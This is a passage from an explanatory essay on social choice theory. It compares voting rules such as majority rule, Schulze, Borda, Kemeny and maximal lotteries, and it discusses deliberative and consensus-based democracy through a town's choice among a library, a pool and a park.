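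- *Universal domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- *Anonymity.* If members exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality.* If every member votes the other way, the result reverses.
- *Positive responsiveness.* If some members move towards a state and nobody moves away from it, a winning state still wins and a tied state becomes the winner.

*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) sketches a short proof. Suppose the town's 100 residents vote only on the pool and the library, the pool gets 51 votes, and a rule that meets all four conditions still lets the library win or tie with 49. By anonymity and neutrality, it can't matter which 49 residents these are or which building they want, so the pool would also win or tie with 49 votes. If two residents then switched from the library to the pool, the pool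 would have to win outright with 51 votes, by positive responsiveness. But we assumed that the pool doesn't win outright with 51 votes, so no such rule exists. The same argument works for any majority, and when the vote is 50 to 50, anonymity and neutrality force a tie.

The theorem needs all four conditions. Without anonymity, the town could give some residents extra votes or let one of them decide. Without neutrality, it could require two thirds of the votes for the pool and build the library otherwise. Favoring one option this way is sometimes reasonable, as when a jury presumes innocence. Without positive responsiveness, the town could require two thirds for either building and declare a tie if neither reached that, or it could build whichever fewer people wanted. Without universal domain, the rule could give no result at all for close votes.

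Positive responsiveness is the most disputed condition. Krukowski (2023), in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, notes that some consider it too strong. Grossi shows that if the town asks only that extra support never hurt a state, the remaining rules all set a quota that a state must reach to win, ranging from a bare majority to more votes than there are members. Equal treatment therefore leads to majority rule only if a single extra vote breaks a tie.

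This condition also matters for the best-known objection to proceduralism. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the philosopher David Estlund points out that a coin flip is a perfectly fair way to choose between two alternatives. If fairness were all that mattered, the town could flip a coin instead of voting. Letting people argue first doesn't answer the objection, because the town could then draw lots among the buildings that still had at least one supporter, giving each the same chance however few people supported it.

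A coin flip treats all residents alike and both buildings alike, but its result doesn't depend on how many people want each one. The proceduralist's best reply is that treating people fairly includes letting their preferences count towards the result. That seems right, but it requires more than impartiality, so Estlund's objection still works against anyone who thinks impartiality is enough. He also objects that a rule giving everyone's claims equal weight can't favour the claims with better reasons behind them. In the town, the needs of children with nowhere quiet to study would affect the result only by persuading residents.

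### Three states: breaking a cycle

With three states, many rules treat all members alike and all states alike, and by Arrow's theorem none of them can have every property that people want. One family consists of the Condorcet-consistent rules, which choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They differ in what they do when there isn't. Grossi gives an example with 60 members, which he takes from the economist Peyton Young:

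| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 17 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 8 | C | B | A |

Of the 60 members, 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C and 35 prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, but they differ in size.

Markus Schulze proposed a method in 1997 that uses those sizes. It has three steps:

1. Write down every majority and its size.
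2. Find the paths from each state to each other state, where a path is a chain of majority wins. A path is only as strong as its smallest majority. B beats C with 42 votes and C beats A with 35, so the path from B through C to A has strength 35.
3. For each pair, compare the strongest path in one direction with the strongest path in the other. The state with the stronger path ranks higher.

| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path the other way | Result |
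|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 33 | B to C to A: 35 | B above A |
| B and C | B to C: 42 | C to A to B: 33 | B above C |
| C and A | C to A: 35 | A to B to C: 33 | C above A |

The collective ranking is BCA, which overrides the smallest of the three majorities, the 33 members who prefer A to B, and keeps the other two. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, a paper he still updates, Schulze (2018) counts more than 200 organisations using the method in October 2026, with over four million members in total. The Spanish town of Silla adopted it for referendums in 2016.

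Supporters of A have grounds for complaint, because a majority prefers A to the winner, B. If C withdrew, A would beat B by 33 to 27. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves that the method lacks Property α, which requires a winner to keep winning when other states drop out. In some larger contests, as *Split Cycle* (2020) notes, a winning state can also lose because a member who ranks it first joins.

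Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, two groups can also choose the same winner separately but a different one together. Suppose 12 more people join the 60, seven ranking the states BAC and five ABC. On their own, the 12 would choose B, which seven of them rank first, and the 60 also chose B. But in the combined group of 72, A beats B by 38 to 34 and C by 37 to 35, so A is the Condorcet winner and the method must choose it. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that every Condorcet-consistent rule that doesn't use chance has this problem for some pair of groups.

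### What scoring rules give up

The Borda count chooses B for the 60, for the 12 and for all 72 together. It belongs to a second family, the scoring rules, which give each state a fixed number of points for its place on each ballot. Counting first choices is also a scoring rule, with one point for first place and none for the others. Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules are the only ones that treat all members equally, treat all states equally and, when separate groups share a winner, always keep that winner after the groups merge.

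However, scoring rules sometimes fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, as happened when the Borda count put the park ahead of the pool. They are also sensitive to near-copies of a state, which voting theorists call clones. Suppose an architect submits a second design for the pool, and every resident ranks it directly below the first. Adding this design moves the original pool ahead of the park under the Borda count, with 202 points to the park's 154. The library gets 142 points and the second pool 102.

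When only first choices are counted, clones hurt an option's chances instead. If the library's 44 supporters split evenly between two library designs, each design would get 22 votes and the pool would win with 31. The Schulze method avoids both problems.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, point out that an organiser may be able to exploit either kind of failure to influence the result, the first by dividing the voters into districts and the second by adding options. They prove that any reasonably decisive rule that avoids both failures must use chance.

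### The closest compromise

In 1959, the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule for finding a compromise between the members' rankings. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of states that they order differently. ABC and ACB differ only in the order of B and C, so their distance is 1, while ABC and CBA differ on all three pairs, so their distance is 3. Kemeny's rule selects the collective ranking with the smallest total distance from all the members' rankings.

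For the town, BCA matches the ranking of 31 residents exactly. It differs by one pair from the 20 who chose CBA, by two pairs from the 20 with ABC and the 5 with CAB, and by three from the 24 with ACB. The total distance is 20 + 40 + 10 + 72 = 142. The next best ranking is CBA, with 144, followed by CAB with 146, BAC with 154, ABC with 156 and ACB with 158. So the pool wins again, though narrowly. In the group of 60, Kemeny's rule gives BCA, as the Schulze method does.

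Since there is no correct ranking to approach, the "closest" ranking is the one that overrules the fewest individual opinions. The 100 residents each have an opinion on three pairs, which makes 300 opinions. Any collective ranking must overrule some of these, and BCA overrules 142, the fewest possible. Young later gave the rule a statistical justification, but only on the assumption that a correct ranking exists.

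Counting every overruled opinion equally is itself a value judgment, because it treats reversing someone's top two choices as no worse than reversing her bottom two. *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation* (2012) traces this distance to a set of axioms that Kemeny proposed, but people can disagree about the axioms too. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) studies a distance that also counts disagreements over the winners of larger sets of states. With three states, this adds one point for every member whose favourite doesn't come first. In the town, BCA still wins with 211 points, but ABC moves from fifth place to second with 212.

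Adding up the distances is also a value judgment. The ranking BCA is the reverse of what 24 residents want. CAB's total is only four higher, and it completely reverses nobody's ranking, since no resident ranks the buildings BAC. A town that cared most about its worst-treated residents would choose CAB and build the park.

Grossi shows that several familiar rules can be described as searches for the nearest consensus, each with its own idea of what consensus is and how to measure the distance to it. The last of these is a rule that Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed in 1876. The table applies them to the town and gives the smallest change that would let each building win:

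| Rule | Consensus it looks for | What it counts | Library | Pool | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | Everyone has the same favourite | Ballots changed | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Borda | Everyone has the same favourite | Swaps of neighbouring states | 107 | 98 | 95 |
| Kemeny | Everyone has the same ranking | Swaps of neighbouring states | 156 | 142 | 144 |
| Dodgson | There is a Condorcet winner | Swaps of neighbouring states | 9 | 0 | 2 |

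In each row, the building with the lowest number wins. Each of the three buildings wins at least one row, so each is the closest compromise in some sense. Someone who calls the pool the natural compromise is assuming that the town should agree on a whole ranking or respect pairwise majorities.

Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute when there are many states. With three states there are six rankings to compare, but with 15 there are about 1.3 trillion. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (2023) notes that finding the ranking with the lowest total is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. Several rankings can also tie for the lowest total. In Condorcet's original cycle, the members' three rankings tie, so the rule doesn't settle which state to choose.

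### Drawing lots

A fair rule that doesn't use chance can only declare a tie in that cycle, but a lottery that gives each state a one-third chance picks a winner without favouring anybody. Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras considered in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in detail in 1984, extend this idea to every preference profile.

Let M(x, y) be the share of members who prefer x to y, minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p gives each state x a probability p(x). It is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

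Σ p(x) · M(x, y) · q(y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of states. In other words, if we draw one state from p and another from q, the first has, on average, at least as much support as the second. No lottery beats a maximal one, so it is a kind of Condorcet winner among lotteries. One always exists, even when there is a cycle. If a single state is the Condorcet winner, that state gets the whole probability, so the town would build the pool without drawing lots.

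The group of 60 does have to draw lots. A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24 and C beats A by 10. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery gives each state a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 24/40, or 60%, B gets 25% and C gets 15%. We can check this by comparing the lottery with choosing A for certain. The lottery gives B 25% of the time, which loses to A by 6, for an average loss of 1.5 votes. It gives C 15% of the time, which beats A by 10, for an average gain of 1.5, so neither has the advantage.

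A is the most likely winner, although both the Schulze method and Kemeny's rule rank it last. A loses only to C, which loses heavily to B. So even rules that always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists can reflect completely different ideas of what is fair in a cycle.

Maximal lotteries avoid the problems with both mergers and clones. Brandl and colleagues proved that, given some background conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets their versions of both requirements. They present the theorem as one way to resolve the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the result from shares of the electorate to finite numbers of voters.

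They also accept that many people would object to choosing a president by lot, even though ancient Athens filled public offices that way. A small group that often has to decide where to meet might be happier with a lottery, because chance evens out over time. A community can also treat the probabilities as shares of a budget or of time, which would suit a festival fund better than a single building site. But a lottery used in these ways only picks an option or divides a resource, and doesn't rank the options.

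### Two extensions of May's theorem

May's theorem uses fairness conditions to single out one rule for two states. At least two recent papers add a few more conditions to single out one rule for three states, but they arrive at different rules.

Holliday and Pacuit start with May's conditions, including a weaker form of positive responsiveness, and add two main requirements. First, adding a member who ranks a winning state first must not make that state lose. Second, a losing state must not act as a spoiler by stopping another state from winning when that other state beats it head to head and would win without it. With a few technical conditions, these imply that a rule for three states must choose among the winners under Minimax, which picks the state whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so the town would build the pool.

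*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) also keeps May's conditions but weakens Arrow's independence condition. The collective ranking of two states may now depend on how many other states each member places between them, but on nothing else about those others. Only the Borda count satisfies these conditions together with continuity and a mild condition on merging groups, so the town would build the park. Maskin's proof treats the voters as a continuum, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite numbers of voters. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) shows that other rules can satisfy the weakened independence condition, so the result also depends on Maskin's other conditions.

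Both papers offer protection against spoilers, but they define spoilers differently. The library is a spoiler under the Borda count by Holliday and Pacuit's definition, because the pool beats it head to head and would win without it. Maskin's definition covers only options that change the result when some voters move them from the bottom of their ballots to the top, so it excludes the library.

In the town, the whole disagreement is about the five residents who rank the buildings CAB. They put the library between the park and the pool, so each gives the park a two-point lead over the pool instead of a one-point lead. These five extra points turn the pool's two-vote lead into a three-point lead for the park. Maskin would count them because, if an outsider has no prior reason to distinguish the states, the expected gap between two of them is larger when a third lies in between. Dowding's drinks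 example shows the risk of relying on this, since anyone who can add options can change what lies between two others.

This is a serious problem for the proceduralist. Both rules treat the residents alike and the buildings alike, and a theorem supports each one. A resident who wanted the pool can accept that the town should use a fair rule and still ask why it used the one under which the park won.

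### Voting on how to vote

The usual reply is that the town should have settled on a rule before anyone knew what the votes would be about. People who can't tell which rule will favour them have to judge the rules on their merits. Maskin makes a related point about his own argument, which assumes that his outsider has no reason to distinguish the states. He thinks this assumption holds when society adopts a rule well before it knows which states will come up.

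This removes one kind of unfairness, since nobody can choose the Borda count to get a park. But residents may still disagree about the rules on principle, for example if one cares most about pairwise majorities and another about using the whole ballot. They would then need a method for choosing the rule, and perhaps another for choosing that method.

Another vote might do little to help the town if the residents already know which building each rule would choose. Suppose they vote on whether to count first choices, use pairwise majorities or use the Borda count, and each resident ranks the rules by the buildings they lead to. The new ballots are then the same as the old ones, with rules in place of buildings, so whichever of the three rules the town uses for this vote wins. A further vote on how to hold this one would give the same result.

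*Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) draws on a literature about this problem, including work on "self-selective" rules, which choose themselves over their rivals. All three rules in the town pass this test, so it can't settle the choice between them.

Another approach has people choose principles instead of rules. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) generalises a procedure called Voting by Axioms, in which a community orders its fairness conditions by priority and, for each profile, takes the outcome required by the first condition that settles the matter. If the town gave top priority to choosing the Condorcet winner, it would build the pool. But the residents would still have to agree on the order of the conditions, which is much the same dispute as before. The paper also describes a paradox in which a combination of conditions implies a rule whose decisions violate that combination.

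Real communities do end the regress. In June 2003 Debian, a software project with about 1,000 members, voted 144 to 16 to adopt the Schulze method. There were only two options, so May's theorem supported majority rule, and a two-thirds requirement would have given the same result. The regress does no harm if it ends in a vote like this one, where every plausible rule gives the same answer.

But the regress ended there because the voters agreed, and fairness conditions can't guarantee agreement. May's theorem also doesn't determine which two rules a community should compare, and with three rules on the ballot, majority preferences could form a cycle. If Debian's members had split evenly among three methods, they would have needed some other reason to accept one of them.

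## The deliberative view: agree on what the choice is about, then vote

Debian's members could settle on a voting rule because they already agreed. The town's residents don't agree, but they can talk before they vote, and deliberative democrats think this changes the problem. They believe people owe one another reasons for what they want before making a decision that binds them all, and that a collective ranking is legitimate if people vote after giving and hearing those reasons. It may be enough for the residents' remaining disagreement to have a certain structure, even if they still want different buildings.

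The political theorist David Miller (1992) used this idea to answer the sceptics. He argued that open discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences, and that a community that deliberates may also be able to vary its voting rule to suit the issue. In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003), John Dryzek and Christian List extended the argument into a general reconciliation of the two fields. They argue that social choice theory identifies the conditions under which collective decisions are meaningful, and that deliberation can help create those conditions. They conclude that democracy is still possible despite the theorems, and that the theorems give it a reason to include deliberation.

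The argument mainly concerns Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain. One step in the proof of his theorem uses the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB, to shrink a decisive group. If these rankings never occur together, that step fails. A town that banned certain rankings would be oppressive, but discussion might make troublesome combinations rare without any ban. The town would then be relying on a prediction about what its residents will come to think, and if a cycle occurs anyway, majority voting still gives no ranking.

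### Black's theorem

A profile is single-peaked if the states can be placed on one line so that each member likes states less the further they lie from her favourite, in either direction. The definition doesn't compare distances on opposite sides of the favourite. With three states, a member whose favourite is in the middle may therefore rank either end second, and the condition means that nobody ranks the middle state last. Condorcet's cycle fails this condition however the states are ordered, because each state is somebody's last choice.

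The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of voters with single-peaked rankings always have a Condorcet winner. If the n voters line up from left to right by their favourites, the median voter is number (n + 1)/2, and her favourite, m, is the Condorcet winner.

The proof compares m with any state x to its left. The median voter and everybody after her have their favourites at m or further right. Each of them prefers m to x, because m either is her favourite or lies between her favourite and x. These (n + 1)/2 voters are a majority, so m beats x. The same argument with left and right swapped covers states to the right of m, so m beats every other state.

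The rest of the ranking follows by repetition. Remove m, and the remaining states still form a single-peaked profile on the same line, so one of them beats all the others and takes second place. Continuing in this way produces a complete ranking in which every state beats all those below it. (This assumes that no voter is indifferent between two states. With an even number of voters, majorities can also tie.)

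On these profiles, pairwise majority voting therefore meets all of Arrow's other conditions. The median voter isn't a dictator, because which voter is the median depends on what everyone else wants.

Single-peakedness also makes it possible to remove the incentive to vote dishonestly, as Hervé Moulin showed in 1980. Suppose each member names a favourite and the rule picks the median of the named states. A member whose favourite lies to the left of the winner would like to move the result left, but she can't do so by lying. Naming a state further left changes nothing, because her vote already counts on that side, and naming one to the right of the winner can only move the result further from her favourite.

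### Three steps to a shared line

Discussion could make a profile single-peaked by producing what List (2002), in *Two concepts of agreement*, calls agreement at a meta-level. People who reach it agree on which dimension the choice is about, and may still disagree about what to choose. He contrasts it with substantive agreement, which at the limit means identical rankings. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, illustrate the process with a discussion of energy:

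1. *People focus on one dimension.* They notice that some sources of power are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, and they come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness.
2. *They agree where each option lies on it.* They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, that natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and that wind is cleaner and more expensive still. The line runs coal, gas, wind.
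3. *Each person picks a favourite and ranks the rest by distance from it.* Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first, then gas, then coal. Someone who cares most about cost does the reverse, and someone in between starts with gas.

Nobody ends up ranking gas last, so majorities can't form a cycle. List suggests, admitting that he is simplifying, that the three steps raise different kinds of question: a normative one about what matters, a factual one about the options, and one about rationality. He thinks the normative step is the hardest. The factual step isn't always easy either. New wind farms are now often cheaper than new coal plants, and where they are, wind is better on both counts and the trade-off disappears.

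Riker accepted that a shared view of the political dimension would prevent cycles. But according to List's later review, Riker expected discussion to produce such a view only on "issues of minor importance." Deliberative polls, which survey people before and after a weekend of discussion, give some support to the hypothesis that discussion helps produce a shared view, with larger effects on less prominent issues.

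### The park overtakes the pool

Suppose the town's residents come to see their choice as one about how quiet or lively the site should be. The library (A) is at the quiet end, the pool (B) at the lively end and the park (C) in between, so the line is A, C, B. Eighty of the 100 residents already have rankings that fit. (That is less impressive than it sounds. With three states and no ties, at least two thirds of any group fit some line, because there is always a state that no more than a third of them rank last.)

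The exceptions are the 20 residents who rank the buildings ABC. Suppose the discussion convinces them that, if they can't have the library, they would rather have the park than the pool. They switch to ACB, and the profile becomes single-peaked:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | A | C | B |
| 31 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 20 | C | B | A |

The park now beats the library 56 to 44 and the pool 69 to 31. The pool was the Condorcet winner before the discussion, and the park is now, although nobody changed their first choice.

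This can reasonably be called a gain. The pool had beaten the park by only two votes, whereas the park now wins both its contests comfortably, and no resident ranks it last. The park also wins the Borda count, with 125 points to the library's 93 and the pool's 82, so that rule and majority voting no longer conflict. Single-peakedness rules out cycles but doesn't make every rule give the same answer, and a count of first choices still elects the library.

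The case against starts from the line itself. No building is the first choice of a majority, so the median voter's favourite is always the building in the middle. Other descriptions of the choice put other buildings there. In the table, every resident keeps her first choice, and those who ranked the middle building last move it up to second:

| What the choice is about | Line | Residents who change | Winner |
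|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet or lively | Library, park, pool | 20 | Park |
| Indoors or outdoors | Library, open-air pool, park | 29 | Pool |
| Cheap or expensive to run | Park, library, pool | 51 | Library |

Whoever persuades the town to accept one of these descriptions has picked the winner without arguing for any building. A chair who opens the meeting by asking how much noise the neighbours can stand may have more influence than one who controls the order of the votes. List discusses a related worry, raised by the political scientist David van Mill, that open discussion may leave the paradoxes in place, while rules strict enough to remove them may undermine the freedom and equality that made discussion valuable.

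A defender can reply that a chair can't impose just any line. The one that favours the library requires 51 residents to change their rankings, while the one that favours the park requires 20. But the difference between 20 and 29 is small, and a skilful chair might overcome it.

Whether the town has gained depends on why the 20 residents changed their minds. The discussion moved the result from their original second choice to their original last choice, but by the end they had swapped those two in their rankings. If they changed their minds because they learned that the pool would stay open until midnight, the later ranking is the better one to judge by. It isn't if they only went along with how the chair framed the question. Their ballots look the same in both cases, but the town could get some evidence by splitting residents into separate groups, opening each discussion differently and seeing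 whether the groups arrive at the same line.

The new profile also shows a limit to Moulin's result. Suppose the town votes first between the park and the library, and then between the winner and the pool. If the pool's 31 supporters vote for the library in the first round, the library beats the park 75 to 25 and then loses to the pool 51 to 49. Their true rankings are single-peaked, but they don't follow those rankings in the first round. To get the protection of Moulin's result, the town would have to ask only for favourites and take the median, or accept only ballots that fit the line.

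### How much people must share

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) accept that List's three steps would together produce single-peaked profiles. But they object that the steps require people to share far more than the phrase "agreement on a dimension" suggests.

Agreeing on a dimension isn't enough. Jonathan Aldred, an early critic of Dryzek and List, pointed out that some dimensions, such as hair colour, have no natural order. Others, such as hair length, have an order that people's preferences may not follow. Someone can prefer both very short and very long hair to medium-length hair. Ottonelli and Porello suggest, on List's behalf, that such a person is really judging something else, perhaps how young a haircut makes someone look. But then people must also agree on the order and follow it when they rank the options.

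A shared dimension must also have something attractive at both ends. If everybody accepts that a choice is about productivity and agrees on the facts, they will all rank the options the same way, with the least productive last. To disagree along a single dimension, they need two values that they see as opposites, such as productivity and fairness. In Ottonelli and Porello's formal version, x is more productive than y exactly when y is fairer than x.

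Few pairs of values are like that. A power plant that is dirtier and more expensive than gas has no clear place on List's line, since its cost puts it nearer to wind and its pollution puts it nearer to coal. In the town, "quiet or lively" passes the test, but "cheap or expensive to run" doesn't, because a resident who wants the pool won't defend it as the expensive choice, though she might defend it as the well-equipped one.

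People also have to mean the same thing by their words and believe the same facts. Ottonelli and Porello think that much political disagreement is about these meanings and facts. People often share a goal but dispute which policy would serve it, or they use the same word to mean different things. Mandatory maternity leave, for example, can look egalitarian or deeply inegalitarian, depending on what someone means by "gender equality." In their view, pluralism includes the freedom to understand a problem differently from one's neighbours, and meta-agreement removes that freedom. They also think it turns differences into direct opposition, because everybody has to take a position between the same two poles.

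They even doubt that meta-agreement is easier to reach than substantive agreement. In many countries, feminists and liberals of different strands have agreed on gender quotas in the name of equality without agreeing on how to think about them, since they held quite different ideas of what an equal society would be.

A further objection concerns the third step of List's scheme, where someone who has accepted the dimension and the facts, but still ranks the options in a way that doesn't fit, can be accused of irrationality. The only real evidence that she has accepted the dimension is that her ranking fits it. Until it does, others know only that she uses the same words as they do. A resident who still ranks the buildings ABC after the discussion may be consistent, and may never have thought that the choice was about noise.

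Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) argue that pluralism about values, beliefs and preferences can coexist with agreement at a higher level. They add that any shared dimension can be "provisional and contestable." Ottonelli and Porello reply that a pluralist society needs room for different outlooks at the same time, not just the chance to replace one shared outlook with another.

A better reply is that a profile can be single-peaked without any meta-agreement, as both List and his critics acknowledge. Some of the 20 residents might move the park up because it is quiet, and others because it is cheap to maintain. Black's theorem applies either way. List and colleagues also describe a less thoughtful route to single-peakedness, in which people adopt rankings typical of the political leaders they identify with, whose own rankings are close to single-peaked.

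The mathematics still holds in this case, but the justification is weaker. The median result was attractive because it was a compromise on a scale that everyone recognised. If residents have merely copied their party leaders, they have avoided a cycle without giving one another any reasons.

### More than one dimension

Energy sources differ in cost, cleanliness, reliability and who has to live beside them. The economist Dennis Mueller, whom List quotes, found single-peakedness a fairly mild assumption once an issue has one dimension, but he found it implausible that issues have only one.

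Ingham makes the objection more precise. People must agree on what the dimensions are and also that only one of them matters. The three councillors who set budgets for roads and schools agree completely on what their dispute is about, yet a series of majority votes could still lead them to almost any pair of budgets.

One of Dryzek and List's answers is to vote on each dimension separately. The councillors' median ideal is $100,000 for roads and $100,000 for schools, so the council adopts (100, 100), and no change to one budget alone can win a majority. But Ben and Cleo would both prefer (120, 120), which is about 45 from each of their ideals, while (100, 100) is 60 away. Separate votes produce a stable result only because the council doesn't allow proposals that change both budgets at once. Mackie (2006) adds in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* that a rule letting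 any member demand separate votes might achieve the same thing without deliberation.

Another answer is that avoiding cycles doesn't require single-peakedness. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that, with an odd number of voters who have strict rankings, there is no cycle if every set of three states includes one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked profiles always meet the last of these conditions. The other two don't require a shared dimension, but List concedes that it is harder to explain how discussion would bring them about.

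Mackie doubts that discussion removes many cycles, since he thinks they are rare anyway. The town's original profile, for example, has no cycle. Opposite rankings cancel out in pairwise votes, so the 20 residents with ABC offset the 20 with CBA, and the 24 with ACB offset 24 of the 31 with BCA. That leaves seven residents with BCA and five with CAB, who can't produce a cycle between them. The town's majority ranking was therefore already coherent before discussion replaced it with another coherent one.

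Dryzek and List also suggest that discussion could make people more sincere, which would reduce strategic voting. Mackie replies that strategic voters don't always deceive anyone. In 1957, some members of Congress who favoured desegregation said openly that they were voting against a desegregation amendment to save a school-aid bill. Dryzek and List further suggest that a community which has agreed on a fixed list of options could safely use the Borda count, because nobody could add options to change the result. Mackie accepts this, but points out that defenders of Arrow's independence condition usually have a different reason for it, which is that they think collective choice should proceed by comparing pairs. Fixing the list doesn't settle that dispute, as the town's three buildings show.

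Discussion can also increase disagreement. In Mackie's example, everyone wants to end a failed war until they discover that their allies include a pacifist, a nationalist who wants to start a different war and a traitor who favours the enemy. He still thinks democracy needs discussion, because people who impose decisions on others should give reasons for them, whether or not this reduces disagreement. That is a stronger reason to accept the deliberative view than the hope of preventing cycles, and it applies even to the town, where there was no cycle.

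### Winning the argument and losing the vote

If giving reasons is so important, a voting rule shouldn't punish people for doing it well. Adachi, Chung and Kurihara, in *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, prove that this is surprisingly hard to guarantee. Their theorem is about rules that pick one state from the rankings people hold after a discussion, and it uses three conditions:

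- *Non-Negative Response toward Democratic Deliberation*, or NNRD. If discussion moves some members' rankings towards those of other members, the result must not leave everyone who did the persuading worse off than they would have been without the discussion.
- *Weak Pareto.* The rule never picks a state if every member prefers some other state to it.
- *No Universal Vetoer.* No single member has a veto over every state.

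No rule satisfies all three.

The Borda count fails NNRD in the town. On the original ballots, the park beat the pool by 105 points to 102. Suppose the 20 residents who rank the options CBA persuade the five who rank them CAB that the pool would be better than the library. The five switch to CBA. The park stays at 105 points, but the pool rises to 107 and wins. By persuading the five, the 20 cause their own first choice, the park, to lose.

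The 20 lost by honestly convincing others and then voting sincerely, whereas the manipulators in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem lie about their preferences. Adachi and colleagues prove that any rule nobody can manipulate satisfies NNRD, so NNRD is the weaker requirement. It is also undemanding because a rule satisfies it as long as at least one of the persuaders ends up no worse off.

The condition about vetoes is weak too. A rule that treats all 100 residents alike can't give one of them a veto over every building without giving everyone the same veto, and then three residents could block all three buildings. So any rule that treats the residents alike and always picks a building meets this condition. For the town, equal treatment and respect for unanimity are enough to rule out NNRD.

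If members' rankings are single-peaked along the same line before and after the discussion, picking the median favourite satisfies all three conditions. The earlier rankings matter because NNRD compares the result with what would have happened without discussion. If the discussion itself brought the rankings into line, the original profile wasn't single-peaked, and Moulin's result doesn't cover the comparison. Communities can therefore rely on this protection only if their members' rankings were single-peaked before the discussion.

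In practice, residents would need to know a good deal about one another's rankings to see that persuasion would backfire. The backfire depended on the park's supporters being only three points ahead, and on whom they convinced and of what. But a deliberative meeting asks people to say what they want and why, so it may supply this information. A resident who sees that persuasion could backfire has a reason to keep quiet, and if she does, her neighbours don't learn what she could have told them.

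Adachi and colleagues describe two ways out. One is to replace the veto condition with a ban on dictators. Some rules then satisfy all the conditions, but they let one person always get her first or second choice, whatever the others want. In the town, that resident could block her least favourite building even if all her neighbours wanted it.

The other is to weaken Pareto, so that the rule has to pick a state only when it is everybody's first choice. Waseda University's *Novel Challenges to the Interaction between “Deliberation” and “Voting”* (2023) describes such a rule, which keeps to a default outcome unless everyone agrees on a single alternative. Nobody can lose by persuading others under this rule, because the result departs from the default only when every member gets her favourite. But if the town's default were to leave the site empty, it would stay empty whenever the residents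 disagreed about which building was best, even if all 100 preferred any of the three to nothing.

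## The consensual view: keep talking until no one objects

A rule that keeps the default until everyone agrees could leave the town's site empty forever. But when the rule does allow a change, nobody loses. For this reason, defenders of consensus think a community should keep talking until it finds an outcome that every member endorses, or at least one that nobody opposes.

A resident who loses a vote can complain that another fair rule would have given her the library, but she has no such complaint about an outcome she accepted. The town also doesn't have to choose between the Borda count and pairwise majorities, because it has no preferences to overrule. Chung and Duggan (2020), in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, start from the philosopher Joshua Cohen's version of this ideal, in which an outcome is legitimate only if it could be "the object of a free and reasoned agreement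 among equals." Cohen admits that even ideal conditions can't guarantee agreement, and says that members should vote if they don't reach it. Residents who expect to win that vote have less reason to look for something their neighbours can accept.

A resident can endorse an outcome without ranking it first. She may prefer the library, for example, but have no objection to the park. Counting such outcomes as endorsed makes consensus easier to reach, but it requires information that a ranking leaves out. Two residents may rank the buildings in the same order even though one would be happy with any of them and the other would object to everything except the library.

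### What unanimity settles

The unanimity rule ranks one state above another when every member prefers the first. The town's ballots therefore give no ranking of the buildings, because the residents are divided on every pair. Suppose we add a fourth state, leaving the site empty, and all 100 residents rank it last. The rule now ranks each building above the empty site, but it still doesn't rank the buildings against one another.

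The result is transitive but incomplete, so it isn't a ranking in Arrow's sense. *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016) defines a consensus as a partial function, which gives an outcome for some elections and none for the rest. An unranked pair is different from a tie. If an architect improves the pool's design and everyone prefers the new version, unanimity ranks the new pool above the old one. If the old pool had been tied with the park, the new pool would now beat the park, but under unanimity the park remains unranked against both.

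While the members disagree, the default stays in place. If the site starts out empty and residents object only to plans they like less than the current one, any of the three buildings would pass, so the town adopts whichever is proposed first. No other building can then replace it, because at least 44 residents would object to any change.

Now suppose that one resident who lives next to the site would rather keep it empty. She can stop all three buildings, even if the other 99 residents would prefer any of them to an empty site. The rule treats the residents alike, since each has a veto, but it violates the neutrality condition in May's theorem because it doesn't treat the states alike. A building needs 100 supporters and the empty site needs only one, so the rule favours people who like things as they are.

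A defender can reply that the other residents should offer the neighbour something, such as a high wall or a payment. This is sometimes a good reply, particularly if the building would seriously harm her. But the default determines who has to pay whom. If the town had already approved the pool, she would have to buy the consent of the other 99 to keep the site empty. And someone who knows the others need her consent can hold out for much more than would make up for the harm to her.

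### Averaging until the scores meet

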